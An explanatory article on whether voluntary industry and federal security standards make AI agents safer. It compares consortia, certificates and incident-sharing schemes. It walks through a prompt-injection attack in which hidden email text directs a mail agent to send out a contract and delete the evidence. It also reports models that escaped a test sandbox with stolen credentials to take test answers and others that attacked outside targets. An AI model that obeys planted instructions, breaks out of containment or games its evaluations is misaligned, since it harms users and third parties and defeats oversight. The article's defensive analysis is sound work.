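# Do industry consortium security standards make AI agents safer? Adoption, enforcement and evidence

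## What are industry security standards for AI agents, and who writes them?

Industry security standards for AI agents are documents in which groups of companies set out how to build and run agents so that attackers cannot turn them against their users and the agents stay within their tasks. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model uses tools to carry out tasks for a user, often over many steps and without approval of each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search internal files, and agents need passwords, data and network connections for this work. Most of the documents are consortium standards, which are specifications or sets of practices that a group of companies has agreed on and no law requires anyone to follow. The main question about them is whether they change what companies do or only describe what they already do.

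When Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI in July 2024, the idea was that every member would follow the same rigorous security standards, in an industry where some firms had weaker practices than others, as Axios reported in *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). The Open Secure AI Alliance met a cooler reception two years later. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, remarked that many such initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. An initiative could both raise security and head off legislation, since a firm that wants to forestall a law may have to improve its security to do so convincingly. The standards may also be mostly a record of what some or all of their authors already do.

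### Why agents are hard to secure

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as an email or web page, contains instructions that the agent then follows. Suppose an agent manages a user's email and can open the mailbox, read the company's shared files and send mail. The user asks it to go through the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. One message, from a stranger, contains a line in white text on a white background telling the agent to find the latest supplier contract, send it to a given address, and then delete the message. The user never sees the line, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. If the model follows the line, it sends the contract outside the company from the user's own account. The attacker does not need to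 steal a password or exploit a flaw in the mail software.

The contract can leak only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to more than the task needs, and can send things out. A mail agent needs to read strangers' mail and send replies to be useful, so developers usually have to narrow these conditions instead of removing them. One way is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs (here, the mailbox but not the shared files). Another is a deterministic control, a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a rule that holds any mail to an unknown address until the user approves it. The rule works the same way however the model interprets the hostile message. Some harm remains possible, such as deleting the user's mail, which requires no outside connection.

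Agents can also exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

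US agencies treat the two problems separately. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices from the national standards agency, the signals intelligence agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. Its central term is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. The hijacked mail agent therefore falls outside the term, because the agencies count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. Several of the recommended controls would limit the damage either way, among them least privilege and a strict list of permitted network connections. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people write AI because of a September 2026 executive order, which Giella (2026) described in *Trump's superintelligence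 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Their "SI agent" is an AI agent in the ordinary sense: at least one generative model, plus software that equips it with tools.)

### Protocols, practices, certificates and laws

People in the industry use the word "standard" for several different things. One is a technical protocol, which fixes the format in which programs exchange messages. The best-known protocol for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which connects AI models to tools and data. According to the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open source projects, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers (programs that offer a tool or data source to an agent) by December 2025, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol. Protocols are partly self-enforcing, because a product that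 departs from the format fails to connect. But this tests compatibility and only incidentally security, so a correctly formatted MCP message can still deliver the stranger's email with its hidden line.

A list of practices describes what a careful company does. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of security practitioners, publishes widely used "Top 10" guidance of this kind for language models. A company's agents still work if it ignores such a list, and the wording often leaves room for judgement. For example, the federal agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to what is necessary for its intended tasks. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the mail agent needs the shared files, since it can answer some routine questions only by using them.

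A certifiable standard sets requirements specific enough for an assessor to decide whether a company meets each one, and a company that passes receives a certificate to show its customers. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, works this way. A law differs because the state can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection. A text can move from one category to another over time. OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) claims that formal standards bodies later ratify many of the standards developed at OASIS, and that government procurement rules cite them.

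Whatever the category of standard, someone has to check whether a product or firm meets it. This check is called conformity assessment, and it can be a declaration by the firm itself, an outside audit or a technical test. For example, if a standard requires that the mail agent cannot send company files to strangers, the assessment would check whether it can.

- With a declaration, the company examines its own agent and states that it complies. This is cheap and quick, and customers have to take the company's word.
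- With an audit, an outsider inspects the permission settings, reads the records and questions the engineers. An audit can expose a careless or false declaration. However, the company under audit commonly pays for it, and the auditor sees a sample of the systems on a particular date.
- With a technical test, someone sends the agent hostile emails and counts how many succeed. No other method gives such direct evidence of behaviour, but the evidence covers only the attacks that the tester tried.

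The third method is less conclusive for agents than for ordinary software. NIST, NSA and CISA point out that agents are nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions. An agent that ignores the instructions in a hostile email nine times may follow them the tenth time. Deterministic controls are easier to assess because they should give the same result each time. For example, software that blocks mail to unknown addresses should block it on every try.

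### The main bodies

The Frontier Model Forum has the closest ties to the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and it announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. The Forum's *Our mission* says that member firms fund it through fees and supply its operating board, and that it does not lobby. A developer can trail the leader by some months and still be eligible, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs since October 2023, including one from June 2026 on security practices for agents.

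Any developer can take part in the Coalition for Secure AI's technical work for free, with sponsors covering the costs, and one of its four workstreams deals with secure design for agents. Its leaders still come from large companies. According to the coalition, people from Google and Cisco chair its governing board, and people from IBM and Anthropic chair its technical committee. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, looks after MCP and other shared software for agents. A place in its top founding tier cost $350,000, as Willison (2025) noted in *Agentic AI Foundation*. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, described that work to Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, as "expert backed, but community driven".

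Two groups appeared in the second half of 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, to build and share open source security tools. Its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, is also advocacy, since it urges policymakers not to place blanket restrictions on open models. The Blueprint Alliance followed in September, led by Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities. Its members propose to treat every agent as a distinct identity with access to specific tasks, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Okta-led alliance unveils blueprint for AI agent security*.

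In the public sector, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance for US industry, and its AI centre, CAISI, handles much of the work on agents. The October 2026 practices carry the name "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI's new name.

| Body | Founded | Members | Output on agents | Means of enforcement | Main source |
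|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six frontier developers | Brief on agent security practices | Entry conditions for members; none for the advice | Frontier Model Forum |
| Coalition for Secure AI | July 2024 | More than 40 partner organisations | Design patterns and threat lists | None | OASIS Open |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | 49 at launch | MCP and other shared software | Incompatible products fail to connect | Linux Foundation |
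| OWASP | 2001 | Open community of practitioners | Top 10 guidance; research council on agents | None | Poireault |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120 organisations | Open source tools; draft scheme for sharing incidents | None | SiliconANGLE |
| Blueprint Alliance | September 2026 | 12 founding companies | Reference architecture for agent identity and access | None; plans to publish compatibility results | Lagonsin |
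| NIST, with CAISI | 1901; AI centre 2023 | Government agency | Ten practices, with NSA and CISA; draft taxonomy of attacks | None; guidance is voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA |

"None" in the table means that the founding announcements and membership rules set no penalty for companies that ignore the advice. The October practices, the federal government's most detailed security guidance on test environments for AI models, are also voluntary, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. NIST's (2026) taxonomy of attacks on agents, released in November, is still a draft and is open for comment until December 18.

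The bodies also divide the work, so the one that identifies a problem may not be the one that can fix it. For example, MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, but the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published an extensive taxonomy for the protocol's security. It helps that several companies are members of both.

### Which frontier developers take part

Amazon appears on the published lists of all five company groups in the table. Microsoft is missing only from the Blueprint Alliance's list, and Google only from the Open Secure AI Alliance's. Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, helped found the Coalition for Secure AI and are top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation, but they appear in neither of the two newest groups. Meta is in the Forum and became a premier sponsor of the Coalition in February 2026, but it was not a founding member of the Agentic AI Foundation.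 SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and the French developer Mistral appear only in the Open Secure AI Alliance.

Founding a group is weak evidence of lasting involvement. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI helped found the Coalition, but they are not on the list of premier sponsors that OASIS Open gave in February 2026, which includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They may have stayed on at another level, and Anthropic evidently still takes part, since it has a co-chair on the technical committee.

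The most consequential membership gap is in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined by August 4, when it proposed its Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations would report agent misbehaviour and near misses in confidence, and the alliance would look for recurring control failures. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed two of the most serious incidents of this kind, so without them SAFE would miss some of the most useful reports unless they submitted them as non-members. Muncaster found no clear reason for the absences. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software firm Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope.

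No Chinese frontier developers are on the founding lists, but their models matter to the companies that are. When the safety filters on American models interfered with its analysis of the July attack, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, which anyone can download and run.

### Telling an effect from an appearance

Membership lists are a poor guide to whether a standard works. The Open Secure AI Alliance went from a few dozen members to more than 120 in about a week, which suggests that joining required little or no change to members' security. Judging a standard requires knowing its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what adopters do and what they would have done without it. Researchers can't directly observe what adopters would have done, so they have to estimate it, usually from companies that did not adopt the standard.

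If adopters of a standard already differed from non-adopters before adoption, an estimate of the standard's effect can wrongly include that difference. This is called a selection effect. The Frontier Model Forum's admission rules create such a difference. Its *Membership* requires applicants to show that they already have processes for assessing the safety of their models, and that those processes can delay or suspend a release. Members would therefore look more careful than outsiders even if the Forum had never published anything.

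A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 80% of a group's members restrict their agents' network access, compared with 50% of other companies. If 75% of members already did so before the group's standard came out, at most 5 points of the 30-point gap can be due to the standard. If the share of other companies also rose over the same period, from 45% to 50%, without their formally adopting the standard, the best estimate of its effect is zero. Both groups improved by 5 points, perhaps in response to a well-publicised attack. That estimate is too low if the other companies read the standard and copied it.

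That last complication matters because a standard can commit the best firms to controls they had not yet put in place, and it can also spread known practice to other firms, including the many that deploy agents without having trained a model or employed a specialist in prompt injection. A standard that codifies existing practice loses most of the first benefit but can still provide the second. There may be a good deal of room for that. The research firm Gartner, in figures that Lagonsin cites, expects the average global Fortune 500 company to have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, and estimates that 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for agents. The 13% figure measures confidence, which is at best a rough proxy for security.

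The two gains also require different evidence. Testing for the first would mean comparing what the six Forum members did before and after they wrote their brief on agents. That comparison could show no change even if a bank's security team had used the same brief to cut the permissions of several thousand agents.

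## What do the agent standards require, and how much of it was already practice?

Most of the agent standards don't require anyone to do anything, and companies had already published many of the practices in them. The best example is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief dated June 3, 2026. The Forum's members train many of the models that other companies build agents on, and the brief's 30 footnotes make it possible to date most of the practices. A few other documents contain requirements that a company could fail to meet, and one draft would have companies do something few do now.

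### The Forum's brief, layer by layer

The Forum divides an agent into four layers: the model, the system controls around it, the harness and the tools. The harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. It sends the model prompts, carries out the model's tool calls, stores memory and runs the task from step to step. The Forum separates the layers because they fail differently. Models and harnesses can fail in ways that are hard to predict, while conventional limits on the environment and tools behave predictably and determine how far damage spreads. A prompt injection that achieves little against an agent with narrow permissions could leak data from one that can read the whole filesystem and stored passwords.

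The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of training for the model layer. Some developers fine-tune their models (train them further on chosen examples) to prioritize security. Some also teach an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions so that the model obeys the company running the agent over a stranger's text. A mail agent with this training should ignore a hidden line that tells it to send a supplier contract to an outsider. The training makes the agent less likely to obey the line but does not rule it out. In its March reply to a request from NIST's CAISI, the Forum called prompt injection a "currently unsolved weakness in large language models" (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

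The system layer contains most of the deterministic controls, such as the sandbox and limits on which folders the agent can open and which network connections it can make. The Forum refers readers to existing frameworks for these controls, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which first came out in 2014. Other controls limit the private data the agent can reach. For example, users of the Model Context Protocol can allow a tool for one task only, and some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent works without the user's passwords. The Forum warns that the effectiveness of such controls depends on how well they are implemented.

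The most novel system control in the brief is CaMeL. It converts the user's request into a short program in a restricted language similar to Python. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks actions against a security policy. Suppose the user asks the mail agent to answer the morning's routine messages. The program would fetch the messages, draft replies and send each one to the person who wrote the original message. The interpreter records the hidden line as data from a stranger, so the line cannot add a step that sends the contract elsewhere. It might still distort the wording of a reply, because a model has to read the message to answer it.

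Developers may add probabilistic controls, mainly classifiers (models that flag hostile input or output). These lower an attacker's success rate but miss some attacks. The Forum advises against relying on detection alone for agent security, which is one of its few outright recommendations.

An agent's actions pass through the harness, which makes it a convenient place to log, check and stop them. An injection can also persist there. If the mail agent stores a false note in its memory (say, that an outside address belongs to the finance director), it may act on the note weeks after the user has deleted the original message. The Forum mentions several defences at this layer. Some detection systems inspect the agent's written reasoning for signs of an injection. Other defences alter outside text so that the model can recognise it, for instance by putting a marker between the words. Link safety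 systems stop an agent from automatically opening a web address that is not already in a public index. This blocks an attack in which the agent opens an address on the attacker's site that has stolen data written into it.

A compromised tool can run malicious code. It can also inject instructions, because whatever a tool returns goes straight into the text that the model reads. Some developers offer a directory of third-party tools that they have vetted. Users can still add other tools, which a company can first test in a sandbox, away from real data.

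### Restricting scope and asking a human

The Forum adds two general principles. One is to restrict the agent's scope, which is essentially least privilege. The Forum draws on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In October 2025, Meta published a proposal to let no agent have all three while research on prompt injection is still immature. The owner of a mail agent would have to choose whether it reads mail only from trusted senders, sees less of the inbox, or sends mail only to approved recipients. Each choice makes the agent less useful, and the Forum leaves it to deployers (the companies that run agents for users) to weigh that loss.

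The other principle is adaptable human oversight, under which the agent asks for confirmation before taking high-stakes or irreversible actions. The Forum acknowledges that some users will click through these requests without reading them, and that nobody can review every output when several agents work in parallel and influence one another. Humans might instead supervise whole workflows and step in only for consequential or uncertain actions, but the Forum lists this as a question for research.

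### How much of the brief was already practice

The Frontier Model Forum presents the brief almost entirely as a description. It calls the text a preliminary overview and introduces five of the practices with the phrase "some developers." The word "must" appears only in the last paragraph, where the Forum writes that security practices must evolve alongside agents. The brief does not commit members to following it, and it sets no start date, minimum settings or procedure for checking compliance. The Forum divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users, and argues that guidance should be specific to each, but its language there is also permissive. For example, it says deployers "can draw on" sandboxing and least privilege.

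Eighteen of the footnotes support the passages on controls and scope, and at least 13 of those cite a member's work. The table below lists ten practices from the brief, with the earliest publication the Forum cites for each.

| Practice | Earliest publication cited | Mandatory? | Could an outsider test it? | Evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text so that the model can recognise it | Microsoft, March 2024 | No | In part, by sending hostile text | None |
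| Teach the model an instruction hierarchy | OpenAI, April 2024 | No | In part, by sending conflicting instructions | None |
| Let users grant tool access task by task | Anthropic, 2025 (protocol: November 2024) | No | Yes, from an ordinary account | None |
| Train the model to resist injections | Google, June 2025 | No | In part, by sending hostile text | None |
| Separate commands from data (CaMeL) | Academic and company researchers, June 2025 | No | Yes, given the code | None |
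| Deny the agent one part of the lethal trifecta | Meta, October 2025 | No | Yes, given the permission settings | None |
| Block links to pages outside a public index | OpenAI, January 2026 | No | Yes, with a newly created page | None |
| Offer tools through a vetted directory | Anthropic, March 2026 | No | In part; the list is visible, the vetting is not | None |
| Sandbox the agent and limit its connections | None by a member; NIST and ISO frameworks | No | Yes, given access to the system | None |
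| Ask the user before high-stakes actions | None | No | Yes, by requesting such an action | None |

Eight of the ten practices are documented in dated publications, all of which came out three months to more than two years before the brief. The practices may be older than their publications, since a company can use a control long before publishing anything about it.

This is strong evidence that the practices existed and weaker evidence that the members had adopted them. Most of the publications come from a single company, and a company can publish a paper on a method it has never put into a product. None of the 30 footnotes cites work by Amazon, one of the six members, so they provide no evidence about its practices. If "some developers" means two or three of the six, the others could still have changed something after agreeing on the text. The Forum does not say which developers use each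 control, so outsiders cannot easily compare the members' controls before and after June 2026.

The brief also covers roughly what members already did. In its March reply to CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum asked for research and guidance on five subjects: access to tools, interaction between agents, resistance to prompt injection, reliability in high-stakes work, and methods of evaluation. Three months later, the brief listed most of these as open research questions, not as practices. The reply also warned that attackers could plant hidden behaviour in a model by poisoning its training data, and the brief has no countermeasure. A group that wanted to push its members beyond their existing practice would probably have started with these gaps, though it is hard to write requirements for problems that nobody has solved.

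An outsider could check six of the ten practices fairly directly, so the Forum could have written those as requirements. For example, it could have barred agents from opening an unindexed web address without the user's approval. A tester could check this by creating a new page, putting its address in an email and seeing whether the agent opens it without approval. Instead, the Forum reports only that developers have built systems of this kind, so a company without one isn't violating anything. Model training is harder to turn into a requirement, because a tester can see only how often attacks succeed. A requirement would need an agreed set of attacks and a pass mark, and the Forum notes that many of these problems lack standard benchmarks.

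### Risk lists and certificates

The Forum cites two efforts similar to its own brief. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and the Coalition for Secure AI published *The Future of Agentic Security* in March 2026. Teams can use the OWASP list to decide which risks to consider first, but it doesn't require them to act on those risks or provide evidence. Security testers can find weaknesses by testing for each risk in turn, but the list has no pass mark, so they can't use it to decide whether a system passes or fails. Much the same is true of the Coalition's threat lists and design patterns.

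AIUC-1 is different because a company can fail it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that works on insurance for AI agents, created it as the basis for a certificate. Companies apply voluntarily but must then satisfy an outside assessor, and the evidence includes the results of test attacks on the agent. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber recommends AIUC-1. It argues that agents need their own standard because general AI governance frameworks are designed for systems whose output a human acts on, while an agent chains actions together, often with no human review at any step. This is a good argument for an agent standard, but it is not evidence that certified agents suffer fewer breaches. The link with insurance gives a reason to be strict, since an insurer loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent and then covers the damage, but a startup that sells certificates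 also wants many companies to pass.

### SAFE, an exchange of findings

Under SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft scheme for sharing incidents, members would have to report what went wrong but would not have to adopt specific controls. A member could, for example, run an agent without a sandbox and still comply.

Members would report cases in which an AI system uses a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also report certain near misses. A company that believed its agent was in a simulation would still have to report the incident. The draft sets these deadlines:

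- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

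Members would also preserve the prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials and records of the agent's actions from each incident. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that the harness is like a flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. The alliance's model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel through which pilots and others report mishaps. Pilots have a strong reason to use it because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is relying instead on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information, and another NVIDIA executive, Julien Soriano, said there had been "very little pushback".

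The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a scheme for shared learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement", although its deadlines look strict. Reporting late would break the rules but carry no obvious penalty, and an unreported incident might never come to light. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probed a boundary and failed. Near misses are also the easiest incidents to leave out, because there is no public record of them.

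Even so, SAFE codifies the least existing practice of all the industry documents. The Linux Foundation says that companies often investigate AI incidents internally and that no widely adopted framework exists for sharing the results. Members that met the deadlines would therefore be doing something new. SAFE might later publish tests, machine-readable policies and reference configurations based on the incidents, which would be closer to a list of controls.

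### Two technical designs

TRACE is an open standard for runtime attestation, in which a computer produces a signed record of the software it is running. A customer can check the signature instead of taking the operator's word. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security firm OPAQUE and the Abu Dhabi research institute TII developed TRACE and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*. For a mail agent, such a record could help prove that a filter on outgoing mail was running, but not that the filter's rules were sensible. A format like TRACE could therefore make other standards easier to enforce, but it cannot replace their security requirements.

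The Blueprint Alliance's architecture is the one that most clearly derives from a single company's product. In March 2026 Okta (2026) announced a "blueprint for the secure agentic enterprise" built around three questions: where a company's agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. In the same announcement, Okta promoted its product Okta for AI Agents, due on sale at the end of April, as the "first and best implementation" of the blueprint. Six months later the alliance started with four questions, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *企業聯手制訂 AI Agent 通用安全模型 Okta 啟動跨國聯盟推進標準化* (2026). Two of them, where the agents are and what they can do, were already in Okta's blueprint. The two new ones were what the agents are doing now and how to respond to an incident.

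The architecture also reuses existing components, including the Model Context Protocol for connections to tools, an open format for security logs, and two specifications for sending risk warnings between products. The alliance adds an agreement on how to combine them. This could be useful, because the Forum's brief lists agent identity among its open problems and notes that current login standards are based on the assumption that software behaves predictably. Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy security chief, said in an interview at the company's conference that the members want to show customers how to use all their products together securely (Gayton, 2026, *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance*). The alliance plans to test whether those products exchange security information correctly, but these tests would not check whether customers follow the architecture.

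### What the federal agencies add

Government guidance can codify industry practice too. In January, CAISI published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asking for best practices and case studies from respondents' own experience with agents, partly to inform technical guidelines. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counts nine trade and policy groups that replied that the guidance should be voluntary. One of them, the app developers' association ACT, added that guidance would shut out small developers if it assumed they had the computing capacity of the largest firms. Other respondents asked for shared resources that a single company is unlikely to supply. Google wanted benchmarks specific to agents, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network called for common catalogues of AI vulnerabilities and attacks.

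The main federal text of late 2026 covers different ground from the Forum's brief. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it follows an incident from start to finish in five stages:

- **Prepare:** put technical controls in place and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work and are secure.
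- **Respond:** collect and keep the evidence, and shut the activity down.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen the containment before the agent resumes.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The Forum says a good deal about preventing and detecting attacks, but little about what to do afterwards beyond suggesting that deployers keep audit logs where appropriate. The federal practices do cover what to do after an attack, and their reporting stage overlaps with SAFE. They are not all new, since the agencies build on NIST's existing cybersecurity and incident response guides and refer throughout to specific controls in its Cybersecurity Framework. The agencies also recommend independent testing, as Johnson reported, but do not require it.

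NIST followed with two documents in November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and academia. NIST plans to update its general incident response guide and may produce new resources for model developers. The second document, a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, defines terms and describes countermeasures, and NIST intends to use it to inform later standards and practice guides. None of the three documents sets requirements for an ordinary deployed agent. The October practices may apply to deployers of highly capable agents, but a company with a simple mail agent would have to adapt advice that the agencies wrote chiefly for training and testing.

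### Which documents a company can fail

A company can fail a standard only if it sets a definite requirement and someone can determine that the company has not met it. Few of the agent documents satisfy both conditions.

| Document | Began as | Who has to follow it | Evidence | Can a company fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Paper from discussions with members and other experts | Nobody | None | No |
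| OWASP Top 10 | Community project | Nobody | None | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI guidance | Joint work by participating companies | Nobody | None | No |
| AIUC-1 | One startup's certification scheme | Companies that want the certificate | Outside audit and test attacks | Yes |
| SAFE (draft) | Proposal by a few alliance members | Organisations that join | Prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records | On reporting only, with no stated penalty |
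| TRACE | Design by five organisations | Products that claim to support it | Signed record of the running software | On the evidence, not on the quality of the controls |
| Blueprint Alliance architecture | Okta's framework and product | Nobody | Planned compatibility tests | A product can; a customer cannot |
| Federal key practices | Work by three agencies | Nobody | Companies keep their own incident records | No |

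AIUC-1 is the only entry that combines security requirements with an outside judgment on whether they are met, and it came from a startup, not a consortium of frontier developers. The Forum and the Coalition, the two groups in the table with the most frontier developers behind them, have published advice with no pass-or-fail test. Microsoft's part in TRACE is a partial exception.

### What a description can do for firms that lag

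Many organisations have yet to adopt existing practices. Okta cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 22% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, which allows each agent to have its own permissions. In the same research, 88% reported a confirmed or suspected security incident with an agent. Both companies sell products in this market, so the figures may exaggerate the problem. But even if the true share treating agents as separate identities were twice as high, most organisations would still lack a control that the Blueprint Alliance treats as basic.

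Such a firm can implement only some layers of the Forum's brief itself. An instruction hierarchy has to be trained into the model, so a retailer gets that protection by choosing a model that has it. The retailer can restrict network connections, outgoing mail and tool permissions itself, often with software it already owns. These deterministic controls are also the ones that limit the damage when the model's training fails, so they may be the most useful part of the brief for everyone except frontier developers, to whom they are the least new.

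The brief is less helpful on where to begin. It recommends no settings, gives no order of priority, and advises weighing security against usability without explaining how. The Blueprint Alliance is somewhat more helpful because it tells companies to start with uniform logs and an inventory of their agents. The federal practices refer to controls in a framework that many security teams already know. A small firm may still lack the staff to apply any of this.

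Firms also lag for different reasons. Some have never heard of the lethal trifecta, and a written practice helps them. Others may know about it but leave their mail agents unrestricted because customers like the convenience. A better description of the risk probably wouldn't change their behaviour, but a large customer's refusal to buy might.

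## How can a voluntary standard change what a company does?

A standard can change a company's decision against a security control only by lowering the control's cost or increasing its benefit to the company. This usually requires outside help.

### Why companies spend too little on security

When a company's mail agent leaks a supplier contract, the supplier may lose more than the company does. The company pays for repairs and perhaps loses some customers, but it has little financial reason to count the supplier's loss in its security budget unless the supplier can make it pay. Customers rarely correct this, because they can't easily tell how secure an agent is, and they may prefer a rival product that doesn't keep asking for approval.

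*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the losses from failed self-regulation often fall on a whole industry, not just the firm at fault. An incident at one AI developer could make customers distrust all agents, or lead legislators to restrict them. Developers therefore share an interest in better security, but each would rather the others paid for it.

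As a hypothetical example, suppose a control costs a company $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million incident from 6% to 3%. It prevents an average of $6 million in losses a year, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. But if the company bears only 20% of the losses, it saves $1.2 million and ends up $2.8 million worse off, so it declines to buy the control. It would buy the control unprompted only if it bore more than two-thirds of the losses.

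### Who can change the calculation

Customers can demand the control. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) mentions that Ford required its suppliers to obtain certificates under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. A bank could likewise refuse to buy agents that lack a security certificate. If the certificate is worth $3 million a year in sales to the company in the example, adopting the control now earns it $0.2 million. This demand depends on buyers caring about the risk, and they may not care much if the agent's mistakes mainly hurt other people.

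A dominant platform has more leverage because it can refuse to work with products that break its rules, as browser makers have done with website certificates. A company that would lose access to most of its market will usually pay for a control, even one that costs far more than $4 million. The operator of a large tool directory could similarly refuse to list unsafe agent tools, but it would need a cheap way to check them and would have to accept losing some popular ones.

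Insurers can charge less for agents that have the control, so the company sees the benefit in its premium every year rather than as a small change in the chance of a disaster. However, an insurer has reason to price only the losses it expects to cover. If the company is not liable for its customers' losses and its policy excludes them, the premium won't reflect them. An insurer also needs some record of past incidents to estimate how much a control reduces losses, and agents are new.

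Customers can insist on contract terms that make the company pay for breaches. Its share of the losses might then rise from 20% to 50%, and the control would save it $3 million a year instead of $1.2 million. Contracts can also set penalties for ignoring a standard even if no breach follows, which is how the payment card networks hold merchants to theirs. Contracts give outsiders and small customers less protection. The supplier whose document leaked may have no contract with the company that ran the agent, and a small customer has to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

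Peer pressure works more through embarrassment than through money. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how the main US chemical trade association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where leading firms could find lagging ones and press them to improve. A low ranking can embarrass a chief executive even in a closed meeting. Peers also know what to look for, unlike most customers. But antitrust rules often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, so a trade association may have little leverage over a member that doesn't mind the embarrassment.

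Shared tools make the control cheaper. If an open source version cut the cost from $4 million to $1 million, the company would install it for the $1.2 million saving alone, without any certificate or audit. Shared tools are therefore the most dependable of these influences when the obstacle is money. They help less when the obstacle is inconvenience, because even a free filter slows the user down if it holds outgoing mail for approval.

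### When paperwork pays better than security

A company earns a certificate by passing the certifier's checks. Suppose it can pass by writing policies and filling in forms, at $0.5 million a year, without changing its agents. If this earns the same $3 million certificate, the company nets $2.5 million from paperwork, compared with $0.2 million from real adoption. Customer demand has given the company a reason to look secure, which it can do much more cheaply without really adopting the standard.

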